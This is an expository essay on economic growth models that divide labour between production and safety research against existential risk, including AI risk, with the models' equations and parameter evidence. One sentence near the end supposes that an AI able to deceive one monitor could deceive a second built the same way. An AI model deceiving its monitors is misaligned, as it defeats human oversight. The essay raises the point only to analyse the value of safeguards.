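# Dividing labour between production and AI safety research in economic growth models

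## What is being divided, and who decides

Economists build growth models to study how an economy gets richer over decades. A few of these models include a chance that everybody in the economy dies, whether from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. They also include people whose job is to reduce that chance, and the economist asks how many such people there should be.

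It isn't obvious how to divide labour between production and AI safety research (research into keeping AI systems from causing serious harm), because a person can do only one job at a time. An hour spent on safety research is an hour not spent building cars or training a more capable AI model. In practice the two kinds of work overlap, and Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Most of the growth models ignore this overlap and assume that each hour of work adds to either production or safety, but not both.

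### Two sectors and three decisions

The usual set-up comes from *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013), which splits the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes life-saving goods. Jones counts drugs and surgical techniques as life-saving goods, but also airbags, pollution scrubbers, lifeguards and cigarette warning labels. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) keeps this structure, but its safety goods protect civilisation as a whole. They range from nuclear non-proliferation treaties to laboratory protection that keeps an engineered pathogen from getting out.

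Each sector needs workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who come up with designs for new kinds of goods. Call the number of consumption designs $A$ and the number of safety designs $B$. Once a design exists, one worker can make one unit of it. If $L_c$ workers spread themselves evenly over the consumption designs, they make $L_c/A$ units of each. Jones then adds up the different goods with a standard formula that rewards variety: raise each quantity to the power $1/(1+\alpha)$, sum over all $A$ designs, and raise the total to the power $1+\alpha$. With equal quantities this comes to $A^{1+\alpha}\cdot L_c/A$, so total output in the two sectors is

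$$C = A^{\alpha}L_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad H = B^{\alpha}L_h.$$

Here $C$ is consumption, $H$ is safety goods, $L_h$ is the number of safety workers, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly output rises with the number of designs. Doubling the number of workers doubles output, while doubling the number of designs multiplies output by $2^{\alpha}$ without extra workers, because any number of people can use the same design at once.

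Somebody has to make three decisions in this economy:

- how to divide workers between the sectors, with a share $l$ making consumption goods and the remaining $1-l$, the safety share, making safety goods;
- how to divide scientists between the sectors, with a share $s$ working on consumption designs and $1-s$ on safety designs;
- how to divide people between research and production, with a share $\sigma$ of the population working as scientists.

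In a town of 1,000 people with $\sigma$ at 5 percent, $l$ at 98 percent and $s$ at 90 percent, 50 people are scientists and 950 are workers. Five of the scientists and 19 of the workers work on safety.

A safety worker, such as someone who guards a laboratory or monitors a running AI system, lowers the danger only while at work. A safety scientist adds to $B$, which makes every later safety worker more productive, so the two are not interchangeable. In ordinary speech, "AI safety research" covers some of both kinds of work, and the simpler models merge them into a single quantity of safety effort.

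Labour is also the only resource in Aschenbrenner's model. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the model, points out that society cannot store labour and must use all of it immediately on some mixture of the four kinds of work. The commentary suggests adding a patient philanthropist who could invest money now and pay for safety later. Without such an addition, society can prepare for a dangerous decade only by making useful discoveries before it starts.

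### Where growth comes from

Write $S_a$ for the number of scientists working on consumption designs and $\dot A$ for the number of new designs they find per year. Jones and Aschenbrenner both assume

$$\dot A = S_a^{\lambda}A^{\phi},$$

and they use the same formula, with the same $\lambda$ and $\phi$, for safety designs. The parameter $\lambda$ is at most 1. Below 1, doubling the number of scientists gives less than double the discoveries. The parameter $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones: they help if it is positive, and they get in the way (the easy ideas have gone) if it is negative. Jones makes the two sectors as alike as possible on purpose, so that when labour drifts towards one of them, the reader knows that the drift doesn't come from one kind of research being easier.

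Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of designs, $S_a^{\lambda}/A^{1-\phi}$. Since $\phi$ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises with every discovery, and a fixed team of scientists produces a shrinking percentage gain. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0, and 100 scientists find 100 designs a year. That is 10 percent growth when the stock is 1,000 designs and 1 percent when the stock is 10,000. Growth stays steady only if the number of scientists keeps rising fast enough to make up for this. When a constant share of the population does research, the number of scientists grows at the population growth rate $n$, and steady growth requires

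$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}, \qquad g_c = \alpha g_A,$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of designs and $g_c$ that of consumption per person. With $n$ at 1 percent, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ at 1 and $\phi$ at 0, consumption per person grows 1 percent a year. Set $\phi$ to $-1$, so that ideas get harder to find, and it grows half a percent. With no population growth at all, growth fades away. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

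The shares $s$ and $\sigma$ do not appear in the formula. If a tenth of the scientists move permanently into safety, consumption is always lower than it would otherwise have been, but the long-run growth rate stays the same. That rate changes only if the share keeps shifting year after year.

It is less certain whether the formula describes the coming decades. In a paper summarised on his web page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of more education, better use of talent and a rising share of effort going into research. Those gains can't continue indefinitely. He also says AI might augment or replace researchers, in which case the number of effective researchers could grow much faster than the number of people.

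### Risk, survival and the weight of later years

The hazard rate, $\delta$, is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the successor to the 2019 draft of the same name, use "existential" for human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives cumulative risk, and the probability of surviving to date $t$ is $e$ raised to minus that sum:

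$$M_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_\tau\, d\tau}.$$

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, cumulative risk after 100 years is 0.1, and the chance of survival is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 percent. After 1,000 years it is 37 percent. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Long-run survival is possible only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. If the rate were 0.1 percent a year in the first century and then halved every century, cumulative risk would total 0.2, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens would be 82 percent.

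"Never" here refers only to human-caused disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural ones, such as asteroids, citing an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 per year.

Most people care less about the distant future than about next year, and economists represent this with a discount rate, $\rho$. They multiply the well-being of year $t$ by $e^{-\rho t}$. At 2 percent, a good year half a century from now counts for 37 percent as much as the same year today. Putting discounting and survival together gives the quantity that Jones and Aschenbrenner maximise,

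$$U = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}M_t\,u(c_t)\,dt,$$

where $u(c_t)$ is the well-being (utility) that a person gets from consuming $c_t$. Both set utility after death at zero. Aschenbrenner regards zero as exact for extinction and close enough for a war that sends the survivors back to the Stone Age for good. He says that his model does not cover a creeping and irreversible spread of authoritarian rule.

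A given hazard reduces the value of the future by a much larger share when the discount rate is low. If yearly utility is constant, the future is worth $1/(\rho+\delta)$ good years, where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\delta$ is the yearly hazard. With $\rho$ at 2 percent, a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent lowers that value from 50 years to about 47.6, a loss of roughly 5 percent. With $\rho$ at 0.1 percent, the same hazard lowers it from 1,000 years to 500. Jones and Aschenbrenner both model an impatient person who gives no weight to future generations. Jones does so to show that none of his results depend on altruism. In Aschenbrenner's model, counting a steadily growing population would be equivalent to lowering $\rho$.

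### The planner and everyone else

Most of these papers assume a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets the whole economy's allocation to maximise expected welfare. Economists use the planner's choice as a benchmark for what an economy could achieve if someone took every cost and benefit into account.

A decentralised allocation is the split that results when households, firms or countries each choose for themselves. It can differ from the planner's because safety research also benefits people who did not pay for it. If a country of 50 million people pays for research that makes extinction less likely for all 8 billion, it bears the whole cost while its own citizens receive less than 1 percent of the benefit. The Deep Dive commentary therefore describes risk reduction as a global public good and says that real economies are unlikely to allocate resources to it optimally. Jones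 asks whether a market would be efficient in his model but sets the question aside, so his planner's split is not a forecast of what anyone will do.

Jones and Aschenbrenner also work out a rule-of-thumb allocation, in which $l$, $s$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed for ever, much as Robert Solow's 1956 growth model fixed the saving rate. The fixed shares are not necessarily a good choice, but they separate the effects of growth itself from the effects of people changing their minds about safety as they get richer.

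### From pollution to AI

This line of work began with a model of pollution. In *Are There Limits to Growth?*, Stokey (1998) modelled an environment that gets worse and then better as incomes rise, and found that taxes and vouchers have an advantage over direct regulation because they give the right incentives to invest. Pollution in her model makes life less pleasant but doesn't shorten it. Hall and Jones added mortality in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) to explain why health care rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argued that extra consumption loses value so quickly that a rich person gains less from a third car than from another year of life. Jones applied this argument to invention in *Life and Growth*, which he first circulated as *The Costs of Economic Growth*, before the 2011 working paper, and published in the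 *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016. Aschenbrenner replaced individual mortality with a risk that everyone shares. He let consumption raise that risk, and made it depend on the total size of each sector instead of the amount per person, since a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads.

Models specific to AI followed from 2024. Jones asked that year how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for growth of 10 percent a year, and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast to adopt a technology that might do irreversible harm. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner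 (2025), in a later version of their paper, object that much of this literature assumes halting technological progress is perfectly safe, which is false if dangerous technology already exists. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, focus on rival firms rather than a planner. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Gan studies the problem within a single AI laboratory under a regulator.

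Only *Life and Growth* and Aschenbrenner's draft, among the models below, divide labour explicitly.

| Model | What gets divided | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stokey | Potential output, between goods and cleaner production | Planner |
| Hall and Jones | Income, between health care and other consumption | Planner |
| Jones, *Life and Growth* | Workers and scientists, between consumption and life-saving | Planner |
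| Aschenbrenner | Workers and scientists, between consumption and safety | Planner |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Potential output, between consumption and safety | Planner |
| Jones, on AI spending | Income, between consumption and reducing AI risk | One representative person |
| Growiec and Prettner | Consumption, part of which goes to avoiding extinction | Planner |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's resources, between speed and safety | Rival firms |
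| Gan | A laboratory's computing power, between customers, capability research and safety research | Regulator |

Splitting output and splitting labour are equivalent when output is proportional to labour. In the two-sector model, the economy produces $A^{\alpha}L$ if all $L$ workers are in consumption. If only a share $l$ of them are, it produces $A^{\alpha}lL$, a fraction $l$ of that maximum. Moving 10 percent of all workers into safety therefore reduces consumption by 10 percent of its potential level, and $l$ corresponds to the fraction of potential output that the planner consumes in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

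The share of workers moved out of production equals the share of output lost only if output is proportional to labour. If production also relies on machines and buildings, and output rises with labour to the power 0.7, moving 10 percent of workers reduces output by about 7 percent. A share of current output also can't measure what society gives up when scientists move from consumption research to safety research, because the move reduces later growth and not today's consumption.

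In Gan's division of computing power, serving customers takes the place of consumption, but capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, gets a separate share. This research improves the services that customers get later and raises the danger along the way, so it is closer to the work of Aschenbrenner's consumption scientists than to that of his workers.

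## Setting preferences over consumption and survival

Moving a worker from a car factory to a safety laboratory costs some consumption and buys a slightly better chance that everyone is alive next year. To compare the two, a planner needs a common unit, which is utility. Nearly all of these models use the same utility function:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\bar u+\log c$ when $\gamma$ is exactly 1. Here $c$ is consumption per person and $\gamma$ is the curvature of utility, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth $c^{-\gamma}$, so doubling a person's consumption halves the worth of an extra dollar at $\gamma=1$ and quarters it at $\gamma=2$.

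The constant $\bar u$ matters in these models because one of the options is death, which has a utility of zero. In most of economics, such a constant would be added to every option and would never change which one is best. Here it is added only to the utility of being alive. The choice of zero for death is arbitrary, but life must have a higher utility than death or nobody would want to prolong it. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the term $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ is negative at every level of consumption. At $\gamma=2$, for example, it equals $-1/c$. Without a constant, richer people would be better off than poorer people, but everyone would be better off dead, and the planner would want to end the world quickly. A large enough positive $\bar u$ makes the utility of being alive positive.

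When $\gamma$ is above 1, the constant $\bar u$ is also an upper bound on utility, which approaches it as $c$ grows and the negative term shrinks towards zero. Utility falls to zero at a low enough level of consumption, and anyone consuming less than that would prefer to be dead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the same preferences with consumption measured in multiples of this zero-utility level, which makes the upper bound $1/(\gamma-1)$.

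### The relative value of a life-year

One year of life is worth $u(c)$ in units of utility. Dividing by $u'(c)=c^{-\gamma}$ converts it into dollars, and dividing again by $c$ expresses it in years of consumption:

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\bar u\,c^{\gamma-1}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The relative value of a life-year is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Someone with a ratio of 4 would give up about 4 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year.

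Suppose $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the ratio today is 4. With today's consumption set to 1, the formula gives $4=\bar u-2$, so $\bar u$ is 6. If consumption doubles, the ratio rises to $6\sqrt2-2$, or about 6.5. A year of life is then worth about 6.5 years of consumption at the doubled level, so its dollar value has more than tripled. Hall and Jones's comparison of a third car with another year of life depends on this effect.

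The effect depends heavily on $\gamma$. Every row in the table below starts from a ratio of 4. In the row for $\gamma = 0.75$, $\bar u$ is zero, so the ratio stays at $1/(1-\gamma) = 4$.

| $\gamma$ | Ratio if consumption doubles | Ratio at ten times today's consumption | Consumption at which life is worth nothing (share of today's) | Most that unlimited consumption can add to today's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
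| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 0% | no limit |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 2% | no limit |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 17 | 11% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 49 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 17.5 | 450 | 33% | 12.5% |

The discount rate $\rho$ does not appear in the formula. As Aschenbrenner points out, when $\gamma$ is above 1, life becomes relatively more valuable as income rises, even if nobody is particularly concerned about the future.

### What the evidence gives

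Today's ratio is the easiest of these numbers to measure. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for $740 more pay. Ten thousand of them together receive $7.4 million for one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) take that figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency, in 2006 prices. They spread it over the roughly 40 years that a middle-aged American had left, which gives $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times consumption per person of $38,000. Assuming log utility, they put the ratio at nearly 5 by 2019.

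Newer figures are somewhat higher. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the US Department of Transportation's latest value as $13.7 million. Spreading that over the same 40 years and dividing by the $56,000 that Jones gives for American consumption per person in 2023 yields about 6. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) also uses 6. A planner for the whole world should probably use a lower number, since Adhami and colleagues find an average of 2.7 across 101 countries since 1960, though they infer most of those values from the American one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 4. They start from an estimate by Klenow and co-authors of about 5 for the United States in 2019, raise it for growth since then, and lower it because their planner also decides for other countries advanced enough to use dangerous technology.

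Evidence on $\gamma$ mostly comes from choices unrelated to extinction. People with more curved utility dislike gambles more, so they demand a higher return on risky shares. Curvature also affects working hours, because extra pay is less tempting when extra consumption quickly loses value. In *Life and Growth*, Jones cites work on asset prices by Lucas (1994) and on labour supply by Chetty (2006), and concludes that $\gamma$ above 1 is reasonable and that values above 1.5 are quite common.

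Studies of saving are more divided. People with sharply curved utility want steady consumption, so they postpone little spending when interest rates rise. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals $1/\gamma$ in these models. Hall (1988) and several later studies of households estimate it to be well below 1, which implies $\gamma$ above 1, whereas Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and Gruber (2006) estimate it to be above 1, which implies $\gamma$ below 1.

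The most relevant evidence is on how the value of life changes with income. In this model, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life-year by $\gamma+1/v$ percent. Jones cites two studies, by Costa and Kahn and by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, in which the value of life rose about twice as fast as income. With $v=5$, that implies a $\gamma$ of 1.8. But Viscusi and Aldy's review of more than 40 studies found that the value of life rises more slowly than income. Drawing on reviews of this kind, Trammell and Jones give a range of 0.7 to 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which implies a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.3 at the same $v$. So the most relevant evidence is also the least settled on whether $\gamma$ exceeds 1. A value of 1.5 looks like a reasonable working assumption, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

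Aschenbrenner reports rates of pure time preference, $\rho$, of 2 to 5 percent a year from financial data and 1.5 percent from William Nordhaus's DICE model of climate change. Recent papers use lower rates, with about 1 percent in both Jones's paper on AI spending and Trammell and Jones. These are modelling choices, and data alone seem unlikely to settle them, because different parameter values can imply the same interest rate. In the standard model the interest rate equals $\rho+\gamma g$, where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. With growth of 2 percent, an interest rate of 5 percent fits both $\rho=2$ percent with $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=1$ percent with $\gamma=2$.

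### Whose survival counts

People who disagree about future generations can use the same utility function and differ only in the discount rate. Suppose the population grows at rate $n$, so that $N_t=N_0e^{nt}$, and the planner adds up everybody's utility. The objective becomes

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}N_t M_t u(c_t)\,dt=N_0\int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho-n)t}M_t u(c_t)\,dt.$$

The factor $N_0$ doesn't affect any decision, so counting the growing population is the same as discounting at $\rho-n$. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts at the higher rate $\rho+m$, because they may die of ordinary causes, at rate $m$, before they can enjoy a later year. Aschenbrenner's representative person ignores population growth and never dies of ordinary causes, so they discount at $\rho$, which is between these two rates.

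The next table adds two cases to the earlier comparison of 2 percent and 0.1 percent discount rates. In it, $n$ and $m$ are 1 percent and $\rho$ is 2 percent, except in the last row, where $\rho$ is 0.1 percent and the population is constant. Yearly utility is constant too.

| Whose survival counts | Discount rate | Value of the future, in good years | Share lost to a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year |
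|---|---|---|---|
| One mortal person | 3% | 33 | 3% |
| A representative person who never ages | 2% | 50 | 5% |
| Planner counting a growing population | 1% | 100 | 9% |
| Planner who hardly discounts | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |

The same discount rate can reflect different ethical assumptions. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, their 2 percent could describe either a household in a population of fixed size or a planner who counts everyone in a growing population and has a higher rate of pure time preference. If the population grows at 1 percent, that planner's rate of pure time preference would be 3 percent.

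Jones's paper on AI spending accounts for future people in a separate term, which has no weight in his baseline. In a variant with modest altruism, he counts as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life, which triples what is at stake. With constant yearly utility, cutting the discount rate to a third of its value would also triple the stakes.

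Counting population growth assumes that an extra person with a life worth living makes the world better. Philosophers dispute this, and a planner who cares about average well-being would leave the discount rate at $\rho$. Using wage data to value future people also requires a strong assumption. Adhami and colleagues assume that if an American needs nearly 5 percent more consumption to accept a life 1 percent shorter, the same compensation applies to a 1 percent chance of never having been born. They concede that a marginal year may be worth more than an average one, because people build up relationships and experiences as they age. Jones raises another doubt in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

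If $\rho-n$ falls to zero, the sum can become infinite, and the planner can no longer rank safe futures. A small positive rate avoids that problem but doesn't always make the planner cautious. Jones imagines an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With $\gamma$ at 2, his planner accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent, and a lower discount rate reduces this limit to 3.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the lower discount rate raises the limit from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too.

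### Incomes nobody has seen

An economy growing at 10 percent a year becomes ten times richer in 23 years. At that income, a life-year is worth about 6 years of consumption if $\gamma$ is 1 and 49 if $\gamma$ is 2. No country has ever been that rich, so any such number comes from the formula rather than data.

The best argument for a ceiling on utility is that without one, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. Jones shows that this happens if $\gamma$ is 1 or less, because infinite consumption then gives infinite utility. He finds this unappealing, and most readers will probably agree. Diminishing returns to any particular good also seem obvious, since a tenth refrigerator adds little to anyone's life. However, disliking the consequences of $\gamma=1$ does not establish the value of $\gamma$.

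The formula already fails at incomes that economists can observe. With $\gamma$ at 2 and the American ratio at 4.87, Adhami and colleagues calculate that the formula gives life a negative value in 84 of their 101 countries in 1960. The value of life falls to zero at 17 percent of American consumption in 2006, or about $6,500 a year, yet people poorer than that plainly wanted to live. To keep the value from going negative, they let $\gamma$ rise with income, from low values in poor countries to 2 in the United States. If $\gamma$ has to change as countries grow out of poverty, there is little reason to expect it to stay constant as incomes rise further.

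A deeper objection concerns what people will be able to buy. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people acquire more horses, and they would be right about horses. Yet a middle-class American today is probably better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else. Trammell's alternative spreads consumption evenly over $K$ distinct products, each with its own ceiling, so that total utility can't exceed $K/(\gamma-1)$. Doubling the number of products doubles the ceiling. The relative value of a life-year becomes

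$$v=\frac{(c/K)^{\gamma-1}-1}{\gamma-1},$$

with consumption per product measured in multiples of its zero point. In the earlier example, where $\gamma$ was 1.5 and the ratio 4, doubling consumption raised the ratio to 6.5. If the number of products doubles as well, it stays at 4, and people getting richer have no new reason to move workers into safety. The abstract of Trammell's 2023 paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reproduced, accordingly concludes that standard models overstate how far growth will shift spending from consumption to other things.

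Only some new products raise the ceiling on utility. A loaf twice the size of the old one doesn't, because two old loaves would provide the same thing. The consumption designs in Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models are substitutes in much the same way. Enough of the old goods can always make up for a missing new one, so the growing stock of designs never raises the ceiling.

Some evidence suggests that the real ceiling on utility has moved. The value of a statistical life is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar, and changes in the utility of an extra dollar can be inferred from interest rates. Trammell and Jones use both to estimate that American lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a fixed utility function implies that it roughly doubled. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the right rate is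 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. Even in the baseline of their preliminary slides, all of the gain came before 1980, and utility has since declined by about half a percent a year.

New products may also explain why studies of saving sometimes find $\gamma$ below 1. People who expect better things to buy will save for later even if they would gain little from buying more of today's products. In Trammell's model, the interest rate depends on the growth of consumption per product. Suppose $\gamma$ is 3, consumption grows at 2 percent and the number of products grows at 1 percent. An economist who ignored the new products would estimate $\gamma$ at 1.5. Low estimates from saving are therefore compatible with sharply curved utility at any one date, as investors' dislike of risk suggests.

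The meaning of measured consumption also becomes doubtful at very high incomes. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological development could speed up enormously with little change in measured real GDP growth. If so, we may learn little about how people live from knowing that consumption is ten times today's level.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters less for today's split than for later ones, because today's ratio comes from wages. With a starting ratio of 4, $\rho$ at 2 percent and consumption growing at 2 percent, the discounted value of survival (all future life, measured in years of current consumption) is 250 at $\gamma=1$ and 225 at $\gamma=2$. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, these become 450 and 242.

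## Writing down how risk responds to production and safety work

A planner who knows what survival is worth still needs to know how much an extra safety worker improves the chance of survival. Nobody has measured this, so each economist chooses a formula that relates the hazard rate to production and safety work. Some formulas attribute the danger to consumption and others to technology. With their original parameter values, two of these formulas give estimates of the same worker's effect that differ by a factor of six.

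### Protecting one person or everyone

In *Life and Growth*, Jones writes the part of the death rate that safety goods can reduce as

$$\delta=h^{-\beta},\qquad h=\frac{H}{N},$$

where $H$ is the output of safety goods, $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is the response of risk to safety goods. If $\beta$ is 0.3, 1 percent more safety goods per person lowers the death rate by about 0.3 percent, and twice as many lower it by 19 percent. A separate constant covers deaths that no drug or airbag can prevent. Consumption does not appear in the formula at all, so making more cars kills nobody, except that the people making them could have been making airbags. An extra safety worker adds to a supply that people have to share. If the population doubles and the designs stay the same, society needs twice as many safety workers to keep the death rate where it was.

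That is a reasonable description of airbags but not of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner instead writes

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,C^{\epsilon}H^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $H$ are totals for the whole economy and the constant $\bar\delta$ sets the general level of danger. One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about $\epsilon$ percent, because it may bring more carbon emissions, more powerful AI or more hazardous biotechnology. A safety worker now protects everybody at once. A better lock on a nuclear warhead, for example, is worth as much to 8 billion people as to 4 billion, and nobody has to share it out.

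Using totals creates a scale effect, which is what happens to the hazard when consumption and safety goods grow in the same proportion. It equals $\epsilon-\beta$. Aschenbrenner's illustrative values are 0.4 for $\epsilon$ and 0.3 for $\beta$. Doubling both sectors then multiplies the hazard by

$$2^{0.4}\times2^{-0.3}=2^{0.1}\approx1.07,$$

a rise of about 7 percent. Growing both sectors tenfold raises it by 26 percent. To keep the hazard constant while consumption doubles, society would need about 2.5 times as many safety goods. If the two values were the other way round, doubling both sectors would lower the hazard by 7 percent, and growth would make the world safer even if nobody paid any more attention to safety. Aschenbrenner points out that earlier work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in which a constant tax on consumption averts each catastrophe, implicitly sets the scale effect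 at exactly zero. There is no particular reason to expect that.

At these values, if the safety share stays fixed and both sectors grow 2 percent a year, the hazard rises only 0.2 percent a year and doubles in about 350 years.

Moving workers has a much larger effect, at least at first. Putting the two-sector production formulas into Aschenbrenner's hazard gives

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,(A^{\alpha}lL)^{\epsilon}\,\bigl(B^{\alpha}(1-l)L\bigr)^{-\beta}.$$

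Raising the safety share from 2 to 3 percent of workers lowers the hazard by 12 percent. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the 50 percent increase in safety workers rather than from the slightly smaller consumption sector. Raising the share from 30 to 31 percent lowers the hazard by only 1.5 percent.

### Danger from technology

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that consumption does not drive the worst risks. *Summary* (Harris 2023), a digest of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, gives the example of bioterrorism, which becomes more dangerous as people get better at synthesising and distributing biological materials. A world that halved its consumption but kept the same laboratories would be about as exposed as before. Thorstad also doubts that more safety labour would be enough. For example, current technology can reduce the risk from asteroids only a little. Reducing it further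 would require deflection technology, which miners and armies would probably use too, and that might make asteroids more dangerous than they are now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner redesigned the model so that technology raises the hazard directly:

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{a}x^{b}.$$

In this formula, $A$ now measures the most that the economy could consume, rather than the number of designs, and $x$ is the share of it that people do consume. Since $x$ corresponds to $l$, safety workers affect risk by lowering $x$. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat bans on risky production processes as lowering $x$, because a ban reduces consumption just as moving workers into safety does.

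If $x$ stays fixed, every advance in technology raises the hazard. Whether society can do anything about it depends on $a$ and $b$. Since $C=Ax$, we can substitute $x=C/A$:

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{a}\left(\frac{C}{A}\right)^{b}=\bar\delta\,A^{a-b}C^{b}.$$

Suppose technology doubles and people keep consuming what they did before, so that the whole gain goes into safety. The hazard halves if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, but doubles if $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1. In the second case, people could contain the hazard only by steadily consuming less. Safety at constant consumption is feasible only if $b$ exceeds $a$.

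Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it does. They also assume that $b$ is above 1, which gives safety work diminishing returns. If $b$ is 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 percent of the hazard, while giving up the last tenth removes 1 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explicit reply to Thorstad is one line in a footnote, where they say they believe the new model is robust to his criticism. I think it is robust to the half about what creates the danger, because the new model attributes the danger to technology. But Thorstad's doubt about safety labour is about whether $b$ exceeds $a$, and the new model assumes that it does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by noting that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth can't affect survival. That is a good reason to study the hopeful case,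 but it isn't evidence that $b$ actually exceeds $a$.

The old and new formulas are more similar than they look. If $x$ stays fixed, consumption and safety goods both grow in proportion to $A$, so $a$ is the old formula's scale effect. But the parameter values imply very different responses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets $a$ at 1, so doubling technology at a fixed safety share doubles the hazard, compared with a rise of 7 percent in the 2019 draft. With $b$ at 2, raising the safety share from 2 to 3 percent lowers the hazard by 2 percent, compared with 12 percent in the draft. They chose $a$ and $b$ partly to make their graphs clear, so neither value should be given much weight.

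An appendix to the same paper derives a hazard from redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk, and each safeguard on it has some chance of failing, independently of the others. If a safeguard fails one time in ten, two of them fail together one time in a hundred. This makes the hazard proportional to

$$A\,x\,e^{-k(1-x)/x},$$

where $(1-x)/x$ is the number of safeguards per unit of consumption and $k$ measures how reliable they are. With safeguards that fail one time in ten, devoting half of potential output to safety cuts the hazard to a twentieth of its level with no safety work. The formula relies heavily on independence, which is doubtful for AI. A system that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive a second monitor built the same way.

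### Danger from each new step

All of these formulas describe state risk, which accumulates with each year spent at a given level of technology. If the hazard at some level is 0.1 percent a year, staying there for 20 years adds 0.02 to cumulative risk, and staying for 10 years adds half as much. People incur transition risk, by contrast, when they move to a new level. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If switching it on carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, that chance is the same whether the developers took one year or ten to build it.

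Their formula for transition risk adds the speed of technological progress, $\dot A$:

$$\delta=\bar\delta\,A^{a}\dot A^{\zeta}x^{b}.$$

When $\zeta$ is above zero and technology stands still, the hazard is zero. Otherwise $\zeta$ determines whether haste is dangerous in itself. Imagine that society develops a given set of technologies in five years instead of ten, with the same safety share throughout:

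- If $\zeta$ is 0, the yearly hazard at each level is unchanged and lasts half as long, so cumulative risk halves. This is pure state risk.
- If $\zeta$ is 1, the yearly hazard doubles for half as long, and cumulative risk stays the same.
- If $\zeta$ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples for half as long, and cumulative risk doubles.

Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new idea has a tiny chance of killing a great many people, is the case where $\zeta$ is 1, $a$ is $-1$ and nobody does any safety work. Every 1 percent advance in technology then carries the same risk, and the only protection is to stop advancing technology. In a later draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones says the model is limited because it leaves out the lives that technology saves, which arguably outnumber the ones it takes. He added the sector for life-saving goods to address this.

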